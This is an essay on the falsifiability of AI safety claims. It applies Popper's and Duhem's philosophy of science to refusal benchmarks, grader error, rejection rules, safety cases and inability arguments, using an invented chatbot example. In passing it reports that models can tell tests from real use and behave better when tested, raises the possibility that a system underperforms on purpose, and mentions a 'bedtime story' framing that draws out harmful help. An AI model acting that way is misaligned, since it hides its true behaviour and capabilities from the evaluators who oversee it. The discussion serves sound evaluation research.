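# Falsifiability of AI safety claims when tests, benchmarks and refusal rules are changed

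## Safety claims, tests and refutation

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as the mark of empirical science, and it applies equally to what developers of artificial intelligence claim about their products. A safety claim is a statement that, under specified conditions, a given system will not cause a particular harm, or will cause it no more often than a specified rate. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test such claims. When a test goes badly, the developer may correct the test, retrain the system, rewrite the rule that the system broke, or decide that a somewhat higher failure rate is tolerable. An amendment is any such change made after a result has counted, or threatened to count, against the claim. Some amendments improve everyone's knowledge of the system, while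 others only protect the claim from the bad result, and an outsider may struggle to tell them apart.

### Claims, benchmarks, refusal rules and thresholds

Safety claims vary in form. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to safety cases, includes examples of absolute and marginal claims. One absolute claim is that the system is acceptably safe for summarising documents inside a company's approved environment, and one marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as the previous version. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as the statement that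 the model is safe enough to release. A score can't establish that a model is safe enough without a standard for "enough".

The score usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a metric that turns performance on them into a single number. Evaluators reuse the items so that they can compare systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. For a chatbot, the items are prompts, and passing often means declining to help.

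A refusal rule is a written rule for which requests a chatbot must decline or answer only in part. A risk threshold is the highest rate or level of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Yu and colleagues trace the idea to safety engineering, where engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. The refusal rule defines what counts as a failure, the benchmark counts the failures, and the threshold sets how many are acceptable. Changing any of the three can turn a fail into a pass even if the system stays the same.

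In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's refusal rule forbids it to help anyone get into another person's online accounts. The developer claims that the chatbot gives this prohibited help on at most 1% of requests for it. An evaluator sends 1,000 such requests, and a grading program marks 30 of the answers as prohibited help. That is a failure rate of 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well) of about 2.1% to 4.3%. Chance is a poor explanation for this result, because if the true rate were exactly 1%, fewer than one in a million tests of this size would produce 30 or more failures.

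### What the failure contradicts

It is tempting to conclude that the claim is false. But the claim concerns requests that people make of the chatbot in ordinary use, and nothing follows from it about these particular 1,000 prompts until the evaluator adds some auxiliary assumptions, such as "the prompts resemble real requests" and "the grading program is accurate". Write C for the claim, A₁ to A₄ for the auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted result, say "fewer than 20 failures". The reasoning then runs:

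1. If C, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are all true, O will occur (with a probability above 99%, since the claim concerns a rate).
2. O did not occur. There were 30 failures.
3. So, leaving aside a very improbable accident, at least one of C, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ is false.

In symbols, (C ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄) → O and ¬O together imply ¬(C ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄). The inference is valid, but it shows only that at least one of the conjuncts is false, not that C is.

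The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century, and Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, calls it the Duhem thesis. Duhem's main example, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory, combined with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. The physicist François Arago thought this refuted the projectile theory. Duhem argued instead that the experiment showed Newton's system of assumptions was wrong as a whole, and that physicists who cared enough could have built another system that kept the projectiles and agreed with Foucault's result.

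Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must locate an illness from the state of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. Chatbot evaluators are somewhere in between, since they can check some parts separately. They can regrade the 30 answers by hand, or send the same prompts to the public version. Each check brings its own assumptions, such as that the human graders are competent, so Duhem's thesis applies again. But a few such checks can make the remaining excuses fairly implausible.

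### The assumptions behind a refusal test

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how the tester elicits answers, the scoring rule, the threat the tester has in mind and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur works at a company's research laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, and this part of the paper is argument rather than experiment. Other researchers have measured the effects of some of these factors. For an ordinary refusal test, four assumptions matter most.

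One is that the prompts are representative of real requests, both in what they ask and in how they ask it. Yu and colleagues illustrate the mix of topics with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hate prompts (95.1%) on one benchmark. But hate requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Weighted for that, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. On wording, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that a test with one standard phrasing per request understates how far a model's safety varies with phrasing. If the invented evaluator collected unusually crafty prompts, a 3% rate in the test could mean less than 1% in use. If the prompts were unusually plain,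 the true rate might be higher than 3%.

The labels must also be correct, meaning that each prompt belongs to the prohibited class. If some of the 30 troublesome prompts came from people locked out of their own accounts, the chatbot was right to help them, and the evaluator has counted good answers as failures. People assign the labels, and Yu and colleagues list the choice of annotators and the disagreements among them as sources of systematic distortion.

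Then there is the grader, which nowadays is often another language model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the rate that a grader reports and the true rate:

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If a grader catches every bad answer but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, a true failure rate of 1% gives a measured rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.98%. The grader's errors alone would then explain the invented chatbot's result, and the 1% claim would be true. If a grader flags no harmless answers but misses half the bad ones, a true failure rate of 6% gives a measured rate of 3%.

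Errors on this scale do occur. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares an automatic grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about model responses. The humans found harm in 146 cases, or 2.9%. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76 and flagged another 233 that the humans considered harmless. It therefore counted 303 harmful cases, or 6.1%, about double the human figure. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports milder results. Two graders from different companies judged whether each of 250 answers gave usable harmful help, and they disagreed on 4.8%, which is more than the invented chatbot's entire failure rate. Their total counts were nearly equal, however, so individual disagreements need not shift the rate much. A cruder detector that searched for tell-tale strings of text labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed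 most of the harmful ones.

Last, the system tested has to be the same as the system in use. Evaluators commonly reach a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while the public uses a website with extra instructions, filters and web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 prompts from two benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes, three times each, with search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the API was right 88.5% of the time and the website 85.9% with search off. With search on, the API scored 80.6% and the website 84.4%. The prompts were quiz questions rather than requests for prohibited help, and the model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 responses, so the study doesn't show how refusal rates differ. But gaps of 3 or 4 points are larger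 than the gap between the invented claim of 1% and the result of 3%. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, models also now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. If a model behaves better in tests, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

If any of the four assumptions fails, the result can look either better or worse than it should. A developer with a bad result has much more reason to look for mistakes that exaggerated the problem than for mistakes that hid part of it.

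### Falsifiable and falsified

If someone can always blame an auxiliary assumption, it may be impossible to refute any safety claim. Karl Popper addresses this problem in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, by separating two questions.

Falsifiability concerns only the logical relation between a claim and the observations that people could conceivably make. In section 21 Popper divides these observations into those a theory permits and those it rules out, which are its potential falsifiers. A theory is falsifiable if it has any potential falsifiers, even if none ever occurs. One answer that helps someone break into an account would falsify "This chatbot never helps anyone break into an account", but no answer from the chatbot, however harmful, could falsify "We built this chatbot with safety in mind". Popper adds that a theory asserts only that its potential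 falsifiers do not occur, so a claim that rules out nothing about the chatbot's behaviour gives no information about it. The invented 1% claim is harder to classify, because a claim about a long-run rate is logically compatible with any count in a finite sample. It acquires potential falsifiers in practice only when the tester decides what count to treat as a contradiction.

Falsification, which Popper discusses in section 22, requires investigators to have accepted observations that contradict the theory. Popper also requires the contradicting effect to be reproducible and described by a low-level "falsifying hypothesis" that has itself passed tests. For the invented chatbot, this hypothesis would be that the chatbot gives prohibited help on more than 1% of such requests. If a different evaluator, using fresh prompts and another grader, again finds a rate near 3%, the hypothesis has passed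 a test it could have failed, and the original claim is in serious doubt.

Tests of language models can be hard to reproduce because the same prompt can draw different answers. Encarnación and colleagues found inconsistent answers across three runs on up to 21% of prompts. A single unsafe answer contradicts the claim that a chatbot never gives one, even if nobody can obtain that answer again. To refute a claim about how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, a test has to find a different rate that others can reproduce.

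*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a way to try to falsify the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend. It sets out a test that the algorithm should fail with high probability if the claim is false.

### Four replies to a bad result

The developer of the invented chatbot can respond to the 30 failures in four ways. It can blame the test, arguing that the prompts, the labels, the grader or the version under test was wrong. It can repair the system, which in effect concedes the claim about the old chatbot and makes a new claim about its successor. It can rewrite the refusal rule. Perhaps the old rule forbade any explanation of how password theft works, including those given in every computer security course, and a narrower rule would allow many of the 30 answers. Or it can raise the threshold above 3%, arguing, for example, that the harm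 is milder than it first supposed or that other safeguards catch most of it. Blaming the test keeps C and rejects an auxiliary assumption. The other three responses replace C with a different claim, even if the developer still words it the same way.

Any of the four replies may be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two standard cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein's general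 theory of relativity. Astronomers defended Newton's mechanics in both cases by adding an unseen planet, so the fact that someone amended an assumption after a failed prediction does not show whether the amendment was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos, a philosopher, thought the history of science counts against simple versions of Popper's view, because they would make too many scientists irrational for holding on to hypotheses after contrary results.

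Duhem's answer was that scientists' "good sense" eventually decides what to give up. He admitted that good sense is vague, that it comes to different people at different times, and that passions and interests cloud it more than anything else, so a scientist needs to be "an impartial and faithful judge". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on underdetermination gives Neptune and Vulcan as reasons to doubt that good sense helps much. It helps even less when the people judging have a product to release. This is a reason to want criteria that outsiders can apply, such as Popper's rules for a single amendment or Lakatos's appraisal of a series of amendments.

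## Stating a safety claim so that it can fail

If a safety claim is too vague to fail, nobody can judge whether a later amendment rescued it unfairly. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), give the example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. A defender of the claim can count every Scot who goes without sugar as support and dismiss any who takes it as not a true Scot. Herley and van Oorschot recommend asking what evidence would falsify the claim, because nobody can answer without deciding what its words mean. Anyone who claims "Our chatbot is safe" needs to answer the same question.

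### Seven choices

The table applies seven choices to that sentence, using the chatbot that fails on 30 of 1,000 requests for help getting into other people's accounts. All the details are invented.

| Choice | Wording it adds | Excuse the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | gives working help in getting into another person's online account | "That answer was unfortunate, but not unsafe." |
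| System version | version 4.2, with the filters and instructions that the public gets | "We have changed the model since." |
| Users and their resources | to customers with no training in attacking chatbots, who ask once | "Nobody normal would try that hard." |
| Conditions of use | in English, on the public website, with web search on | "We never meant people to use it that way." |
| Tolerated rate | on at most 1% of requests for such help | "A few bad answers prove nothing." |
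| Period | from 1 March to 31 August | "The rate will come down in time." |
| Withdrawal result | we will withdraw the claim if an outside evaluator finds 20 or more failures in 1,000 such requests | "Thirty is within the normal range." |

Put together, the claim reads:

> This claim covers version 4.2 of the chatbot, as released to the public in English on our website with web search on, from 1 March to 31 August. When customers with no training in attacking chatbots ask once for help getting into another person's online account, the chatbot will give working help on at most 1% of requests. We will withdraw this claim if an outside evaluator finds that the chatbot gave working help on 20 or more of 1,000 such requests.

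This claim is much less marketable than "our chatbot is safe", but 30 failures now count against it under the developer's own rule.

Proposals for AI safety cases already include several of these choices. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case as a rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys it in a specific setting. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, over a fixed deployment window, and a longer window requires a new assessment. They also ask developers to break "won't cause a catastrophe" into narrower claims, for example that the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will not leave the server. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe each risk by attacker, method and target.

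The test result that would lead a developer to withdraw a safety claim gets less attention, though Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors revoke a system's certificate if new evidence invalidates its safety case. A developer who names this result in advance specifies what that evidence would be before anyone knows the test's outcome.

Each choice also narrows the claim. The invented developer's claim doesn't cover people who rephrase a refused request ten times, or who ask in Welsh. A reader who worries about those people can at least see the need for a separate claim. But if the developer narrows the claim too far, it covers only the few requests that the chatbot was always going to refuse, so testing it is easy but has little value.

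### Why a rate needs a rejection rule

A true failure rate of 1% could produce any number of failures in a test, even 1,000 in 1,000 requests, though the probability of that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. The tester therefore needs a rejection rule, which sets how many failures in how many trials will count as a refutation.

Under any such rule, the tester may reject a true claim because of bad luck or keep a false one because of good luck. The chances of rejecting the 1% claim about the invented chatbot under two possible rules, assuming the requests are independent, are as follows.

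| True failure rate | Reject at 16 or more failures in 1,000 | Reject at 20 or more failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (claim true) | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2% (claim false) | 85% | 53% |
| 3% (claim false) | over 99% | 98% |

Both rules are defensible. A developer who stands to lose a lot by withdrawing a true claim will prefer 20, while people whose accounts are at risk have reason to prefer 16. But if nobody has chosen a rule before the evaluator finds 18 failures, the developer can pick 20, a critic can pick 16, and the test won't settle their disagreement. The parties should therefore choose the rule before testing begins. They should also fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise the developer could wait for a lucky stretch and stop the test there.

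A pass may also be weak evidence for the claim. Under the 20-failure rule in the table, a chatbot with double the claimed failure rate still passes almost half the time.

### What a clean test shows

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put a ceiling on it. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

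1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 500 trials gives a bound of about 0.6%, and no failures in 1,000 trials gives about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to almost 0.5%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures.

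The bound depends on the number of independent trials. If the 1,000 prompts are really 50 requests, each in 20 wordings, and the chatbot treats all wordings of a request alike, the evaluator has run only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6%. A grader that misses half of the bad answers doubles the bound. The bound also holds only for requests drawn from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover requests from someone who deliberately looks for unusual ones.

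The rule does not help with the most serious harms. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% threshold for the probability of a catastrophe during a whole deployment, but nobody can run 3,000 deployments and count the catastrophes. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought evaluators could not yet assess quantitative ones reliably, though they concede that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. When nobody can count trials, the case for a low probability has to rest on an argument with steps that can be refuted.

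### Herley's asymmetry

However many clean trials an evaluator runs, the ceiling never reaches zero. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the same one-sidedness in computer security and draws a less obvious conclusion about the measures that experts recommend. The argument goes like this:

1. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. Anyone who sees a bad outcome knows that the system is not in Y.
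2. A spell without bad outcomes doesn't show that the system is in Y, because the bad outcome may still be to come. No observation can ever show that a system belongs to Y.
3. Consider the claim that some measure X is necessary for security, so that every system in Y has X. Only a secure system without X would contradict it. By step 2, nobody can ever observe that a system is secure, so nobody can refute the claim.
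4. Now consider the claim that X is sufficient for security, so that every system with X is in Y. One successful attack on a system with X refutes it.

Herley reports that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone may still guess his.

A new attack can therefore always justify adding a security measure, but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary, so the measures accumulate. Herley cites a calculation that someone who follows the advice to use a different password for every account must remember 4,525 random bits if they have 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords. That is comparable to memorising π to 1,362 places.

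A claim that a measure "improves" security, rather than that it is necessary, can still be impossible to refute. If people with and without the measure fare equally well, its defenders can reply that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare equally well until a ship sinks. Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If the conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender of the measure can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Naming a period also helps. "Somebody will guess this password" can't be refuted unless it has a deadline, such as "by the end of the year".

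*The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a Schneier on Security blog post about Herley's paper, calls the paper's argument "both true and not true". It agrees that security tends to ratchet upwards, as with the airport rule that passengers take off their shoes, but adds that people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this is often more of an art than a science.

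Much of the argument applies to AI. "No chatbot is safe without an output filter" is a claim of necessity, and years of trouble-free service from an unfiltered chatbot would not refute it. Such a record also would not refute a critic who calls a model dangerous without saying when or how often it will cause harm. Both critics and developers should say what would change their minds.

There are two important differences, however. The first is that AI evaluators can more easily run experiments that would be awkward to run on the public. They can switch the filter off in a copy of the chatbot, send both versions the same 1,000 requests and compare the failure rates. If the rates are the same, that is evidence against the claim that the filter reduces failures on such requests. This method works only for common failures. Herley points out that for an attack that hits one user in a million each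 year, a comparison would probably have to cover millions of users for several years, and a catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to test for. His asymmetry therefore applies most strongly to the harms that people worry about most.

The second difference makes matters worse, because Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. The owner of an emptied bank account will usually notice, but a developer may never learn that its chatbot helped a thief. Even the claim that the safeguards are sufficient can then go unrefuted when they fail.

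### Improvement through counterexamples

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a large software system, and explains why with nine challenges that attackers routinely exploit. One is that developers may not know which properties a secure system must have. His example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, which its developers verified with about 200,000 lines of proof. The proof covered the confidentiality of data, but nobody had thought to require that secret-dependent code take constant time to run. A few years later, the Spectre attack bypassed the proof by measuring tiny differences in that time.

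Böhme's response, which he takes from Popper and from Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics, is to treat every security claim as provisional and improve it by means of counterexamples:

1. Protect the system with some defence.
2. Look for a successful attack on the system in spite of the defence, for example by paying outsiders to report flaws.
3. Repair the system, find out why the defence failed, and change the defence so that it stops the most general version of the attack.
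4. Go back to step 2.

The third step is demanding. If a chatbot explains how to steal an account when the user asks for it as a bedtime story, Böhme would want the developer to find out why a fictional frame works at all, even though blocking the words "bedtime story" would repair the system in a sense.

*How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) argues that security is a matter of degree and that developers should measure it by the resources it takes to attack a system. For example, hackers kept finding ways around Apple's restrictions on iPhones, and Apple kept adding defences. Eventually, a flaw that had once been enough for a complete break-in was only the start of a year's work. No single defence was sufficient, but together they made the phones much harder to attack. The article recommends that developers say they have failed to find counterexamples, rather than claim that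 their defences are effective.

The claim "We found no way to make the chatbot help a thief" is only as strong as the search behind it. Böhme observes that a system may seem secure merely because nobody has a reason to attack it, and that a system with many published flaws may be more secure than one with none. A developer who makes such a claim therefore needs to report who searched, for how long and for what reward. A developer who offers a large reward and gets no reports has better evidence than one who asked a few colleagues to try it briefly.

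Herley's argument need not cause despair about whether a system is secure enough, since people can refute claims of sufficiency and replace them with better ones. This loop does little to test claims that a defence is necessary, because each round strengthens or adds a defence without showing that any defence was unnecessary.

### "The system cannot do it"

Some safety cases rest on an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe with respect to X because it cannot do X. Clymer and colleagues take inability to mean that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to modify. The claim is false if even one person does X with the system's help and could not have done it otherwise.

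But if X is building a biological weapon, nobody wants to wait for the refutation or to stage it. Evaluators use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless exercises that a system should fail if it can't do X. Goemans and colleagues work through an example for cyberattacks, in which the claims become more specific step by step:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
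3. It scores below the apprentice's level on two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
4. It scored below that level in a particular set-up, for instance working by itself with some human oversight.

A high score refutes the fourth claim but doesn't by itself refute the second, because the developer can reply that real infrastructure is harder to attack than the exercises. To rule out that reply, the developer would have to agree beforehand to withdraw the second claim too if the score exceeds the threshold. A low score could understate the system's ability. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the system does badly or fail to draw out its full ability, and that a system might one day underperform on purpose.

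The assumptions that are easiest to miss concern effort. Clymer and colleagues list six conditions for an inability argument. The last is that the red team, the people who try to misuse the system on the evaluators' behalf, is "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding ways to cause harm. They admit that this could be difficult to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of trying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up a working method. A red team that spends 200 hours has a 2% chance of finding one, while users who spend 100,000 hours in total are almost certain to. The red team's failure would therefore not show that users will fail too, even if no user is cleverer than the red team.

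Users may also have better resources than the evaluators. A hostile government may own a private collection of software flaws, as Goemans and colleagues mention, and could use it to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Other users may write better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools), possibly after the test is over. Both groups of researchers recommend a safety margin. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, evaluators show that the system also fails much easier versions of the task, so that a moderate improvement would not make it dangerous.

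Goemans and colleagues think that modest effort from evaluators may be enough where the threat comes from unsophisticated attackers, but that more capable attackers call for more thorough attempts. A refutable inability claim would therefore state that nobody with less than a specified amount of time, money, skill and data can do X with this version before a specified date. The date matters most for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the model along with the claim.

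Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and, as models improved, move on to arguments about safeguards and the system's behaviour. They thought a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question. A developer who moves from "it cannot do X" to "our safeguards stop it from doing X" has made a new claim, which the evidence for inability doesn't support.

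### When the system or the words change

Even a well-specified claim can become impossible to check. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that recent claims about language models fail Popper's requirement that a claim be refutable. Developers keep most training data private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. Developers also update most major models continually, so even the original experimenters may be unable to repeat an experiment from a complete transcript. Mossel wants researchers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model's architecture and weights, and the full record of prompts and responses.

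His complaint is about claims that models reason and make scientific discoveries, and only part of it applies to safety. Private training data is a problem if the developer may have trained the chatbot on the test prompts, since the chatbot could then refuse those prompts and still help with other harmful requests. An evaluator can reduce this risk with a held-out test, whose items are kept secret from the people who build and repair the system. Outsiders don't need the training data to refute a claim that the chatbot won't do something, because they can refute it by getting the chatbot to do it.

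Continual updates are harder to deal with. If the invented developer replaces version 4.2 a week after the 30 failures and takes it offline, nobody can repeat the test. The claim is still falsifiable in principle, but evaluators no longer have the system they would need to falsify it. Naming the version in the claim is useful only if evaluators can access that version throughout the stated period.

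The meanings of the terms in a safety claim can also change. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have taken terms such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and weakened their meanings, so that AI products seem to meet standards that they do not meet. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous or undesirable ways. The paper is mainly about military uses and critical infrastructure, but the accusation is more general.

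Clymer and colleagues' definition of a safety case covers only catastrophes, such as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so a system that regularly harmed a few people at a time could satisfy it. However, they say that the definition is specific to their report, and they attach a probability and a period to it. A narrow definition does little damage when everyone can see it, but it becomes harmful when a company leaves it out and announces that the system "has a safety case".

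Khlaaf and West object even more strongly to who chooses the tolerated rate. They contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk people already accepted in everyday life. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. By that standard, the invented chatbot's claim is still deficient after all seven choices. An evaluator can refute the 1% claim, but the developer picked the figure, and none of the people whose accounts are at risk agreed to it.

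## Judging a single amendment: Popper's rules

Popper expected people to defend their theories after bad results, and he wrote rules for how they may do so. His opponent in *Falsifiability* is the conventionalist, who thinks no experiment can refute the laws of nature because they are definitions that scientists choose for their simplicity. Popper admits that he cannot argue conventionalists out of this view, and that a theory's logical form alone doesn't show whether it is refutable, because that also depends on what its defenders do when an experiment goes against it. His solution is to decide in advance never to save a theory by a "conventionalist stratagem". A safety claim needs the same decision. The invented developer's 1% claim specifies a version, a period and a withdrawal result, but 30 failures in 1,000 will refute it only if the developer doesn't then use such a stratagem to save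 it.

### Four stratagems

Popper lists four ways around a bad result and gives a rule against each. The quotations in the last column are invented.

| Stratagem | Popper's rule | What a chatbot developer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Add an ad hoc hypothesis | Accept an added assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable | "Something must have interfered with the test." |
| Alter a definition | Examine the altered system again as if it were new, and never alter a meaning on the quiet | "By 'working help' we meant complete instructions." |
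| Doubt the experimenter | Accept an experiment that others can check, unless counter-experiments tell against it | "That evaluator is careless." |
| Doubt the theoretician | Disregard appeals to derivations that nobody has yet produced | "A proper analysis will show that our claim never implied fewer than 20 failures." |

Anyone who can change definitions freely can make any claim irrefutable. *Falsifiability* mentions the philosopher Hans Cornelius, who held that the melting point of lead is part of the definition of "lead". On his view, a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature wouldn't be lead. Popper replies that the melting point is a fact about an element with a particular atomic structure, whatever we call the element. A developer who decides that an answer is "working help" only if a theft follows is protecting its claim in the same way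 as Cornelius.

Doubting the experimenter is sometimes reasonable, and Popper grants that physicists may be right to dismiss reports of occult phenomena this way. But if other people can repeat the experiment, anyone who rejects it has to produce a better one. So the invented developer can't just call the evaluator careless, but needs a more careful evaluator to repeat the test and find fewer than 20 failures.

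The rule about theoreticians is similar. A prediction follows from a claim only through an argument, which can contain a mistake. A developer may point out such a mistake but may not just promise that somebody will eventually find one. Popper's example of such faith is the conventionalist Hugo Dingler, who believed that physicists would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation.

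Popper thought his list was incomplete and expected people outside physics to keep inventing new stratagems. He recommended that scientists retest a theory whenever they find that a stratagem has rescued it.

### What an added assumption has to rule out

The most important rule here concerns added assumptions. According to *Falsifiability*, an added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the system more testable, which means that the system "prohibits more". To apply this rule, one compares the system's potential falsifiers before and after the amendment.

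Suppose the invented developer could say either that something interfered with the evaluator's test or that the evaluator had reached a copy of the chatbot with its output filter switched off. The table shows how each excuse changes what the 1% claim and its auxiliary assumptions together rule out.

| Possible observation | Before the excuse | "Something interfered" | "The filter was off" |
|---|---|---|---|
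| 20 or more failures in the evaluator's test | Rules out | Permits | Permits |
| 20 or more failures in a repeat on the public website | Rules out | Permits | Rules out |
| A server log showing that the filter was on during the test | Permits | Permits | Rules out |
| Only 5 failures when a copy without the filter gets the same 1,000 prompts | Permits | Permits | Rules out |

Either excuse would remove the contradiction between the claim and the 30 failures. "Something interfered" also removes every other potential falsifier in the table, because something might interfere with the repeat as well. It is an ad hoc amendment, one that removes a contradiction without making the claim testable in any new way. "The filter was off" removes one potential falsifier and adds two, and an outsider with access to the log could check it in an afternoon.

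An amendment meant to rescue a system must permit the observed result that the old system ruled out, so at least one potential falsifier always drops out. The amended system therefore can't rule out everything the old one did and something more, as Popper's wording suggests it should. The philosopher Worrall is more exact when he writes of including a new auxiliary assumption "at the cost of another". In the example, "the filter was off" replaces "the evaluator tested the public version". A fair application of the rule therefore needs two lists, one of the observations that the claim used to rule out and now permits, and one of those it used to permit and now rules out. If both lists are long, reasonable people may disagree about whether the claim has become more testable overall, and Popper spends ten sections of his book on how to compare degrees of testability. If the second list is empty,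 it is easier to see that the claim has not become more testable.

Popper's model of a good addition to a theory is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids any two electrons in an atom to share the same quantum state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his more familiar examples. The astronomers who postulated Neptune could say where to look for it. In Popper's view, when capitalism did not collapse as predicted, Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries, but they did not specify which actions had saved it or what to expect next. A developer does the same by blaming "adversarial users" for a bad month without saying how to recognise such users or how the chatbot will perform without them.

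An assumption that passes Popper's test may still be false. The assumption that a planet Vulcan existed passed, because astronomers could look for it, but there was no such planet. An outsider can use the rule to decide which excuses are worth investigating, but has to investigate them to find out whether they are true.

### One-off errors and altered meanings

Popper makes an exception for some assumptions that add nothing testable. For example, a physicist may attribute a strange reading to error if nobody can reproduce it. *Falsifiability* calls such assumptions "quite harmless" because they concern a single event and don't really belong to the theory, which later observations can still refute.

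The exception needs care with chatbots. The same prompt can draw different answers, so a harmful answer may be genuine even if nobody can reproduce it. The developer should have some sign of a recording error before dismissing the answer as one. Blaming a glitch for one strange answer is a harmless singular assumption, but a developer who does this for 30 answers is relying on a general hypothesis about glitches, which should be judged by the main rule.

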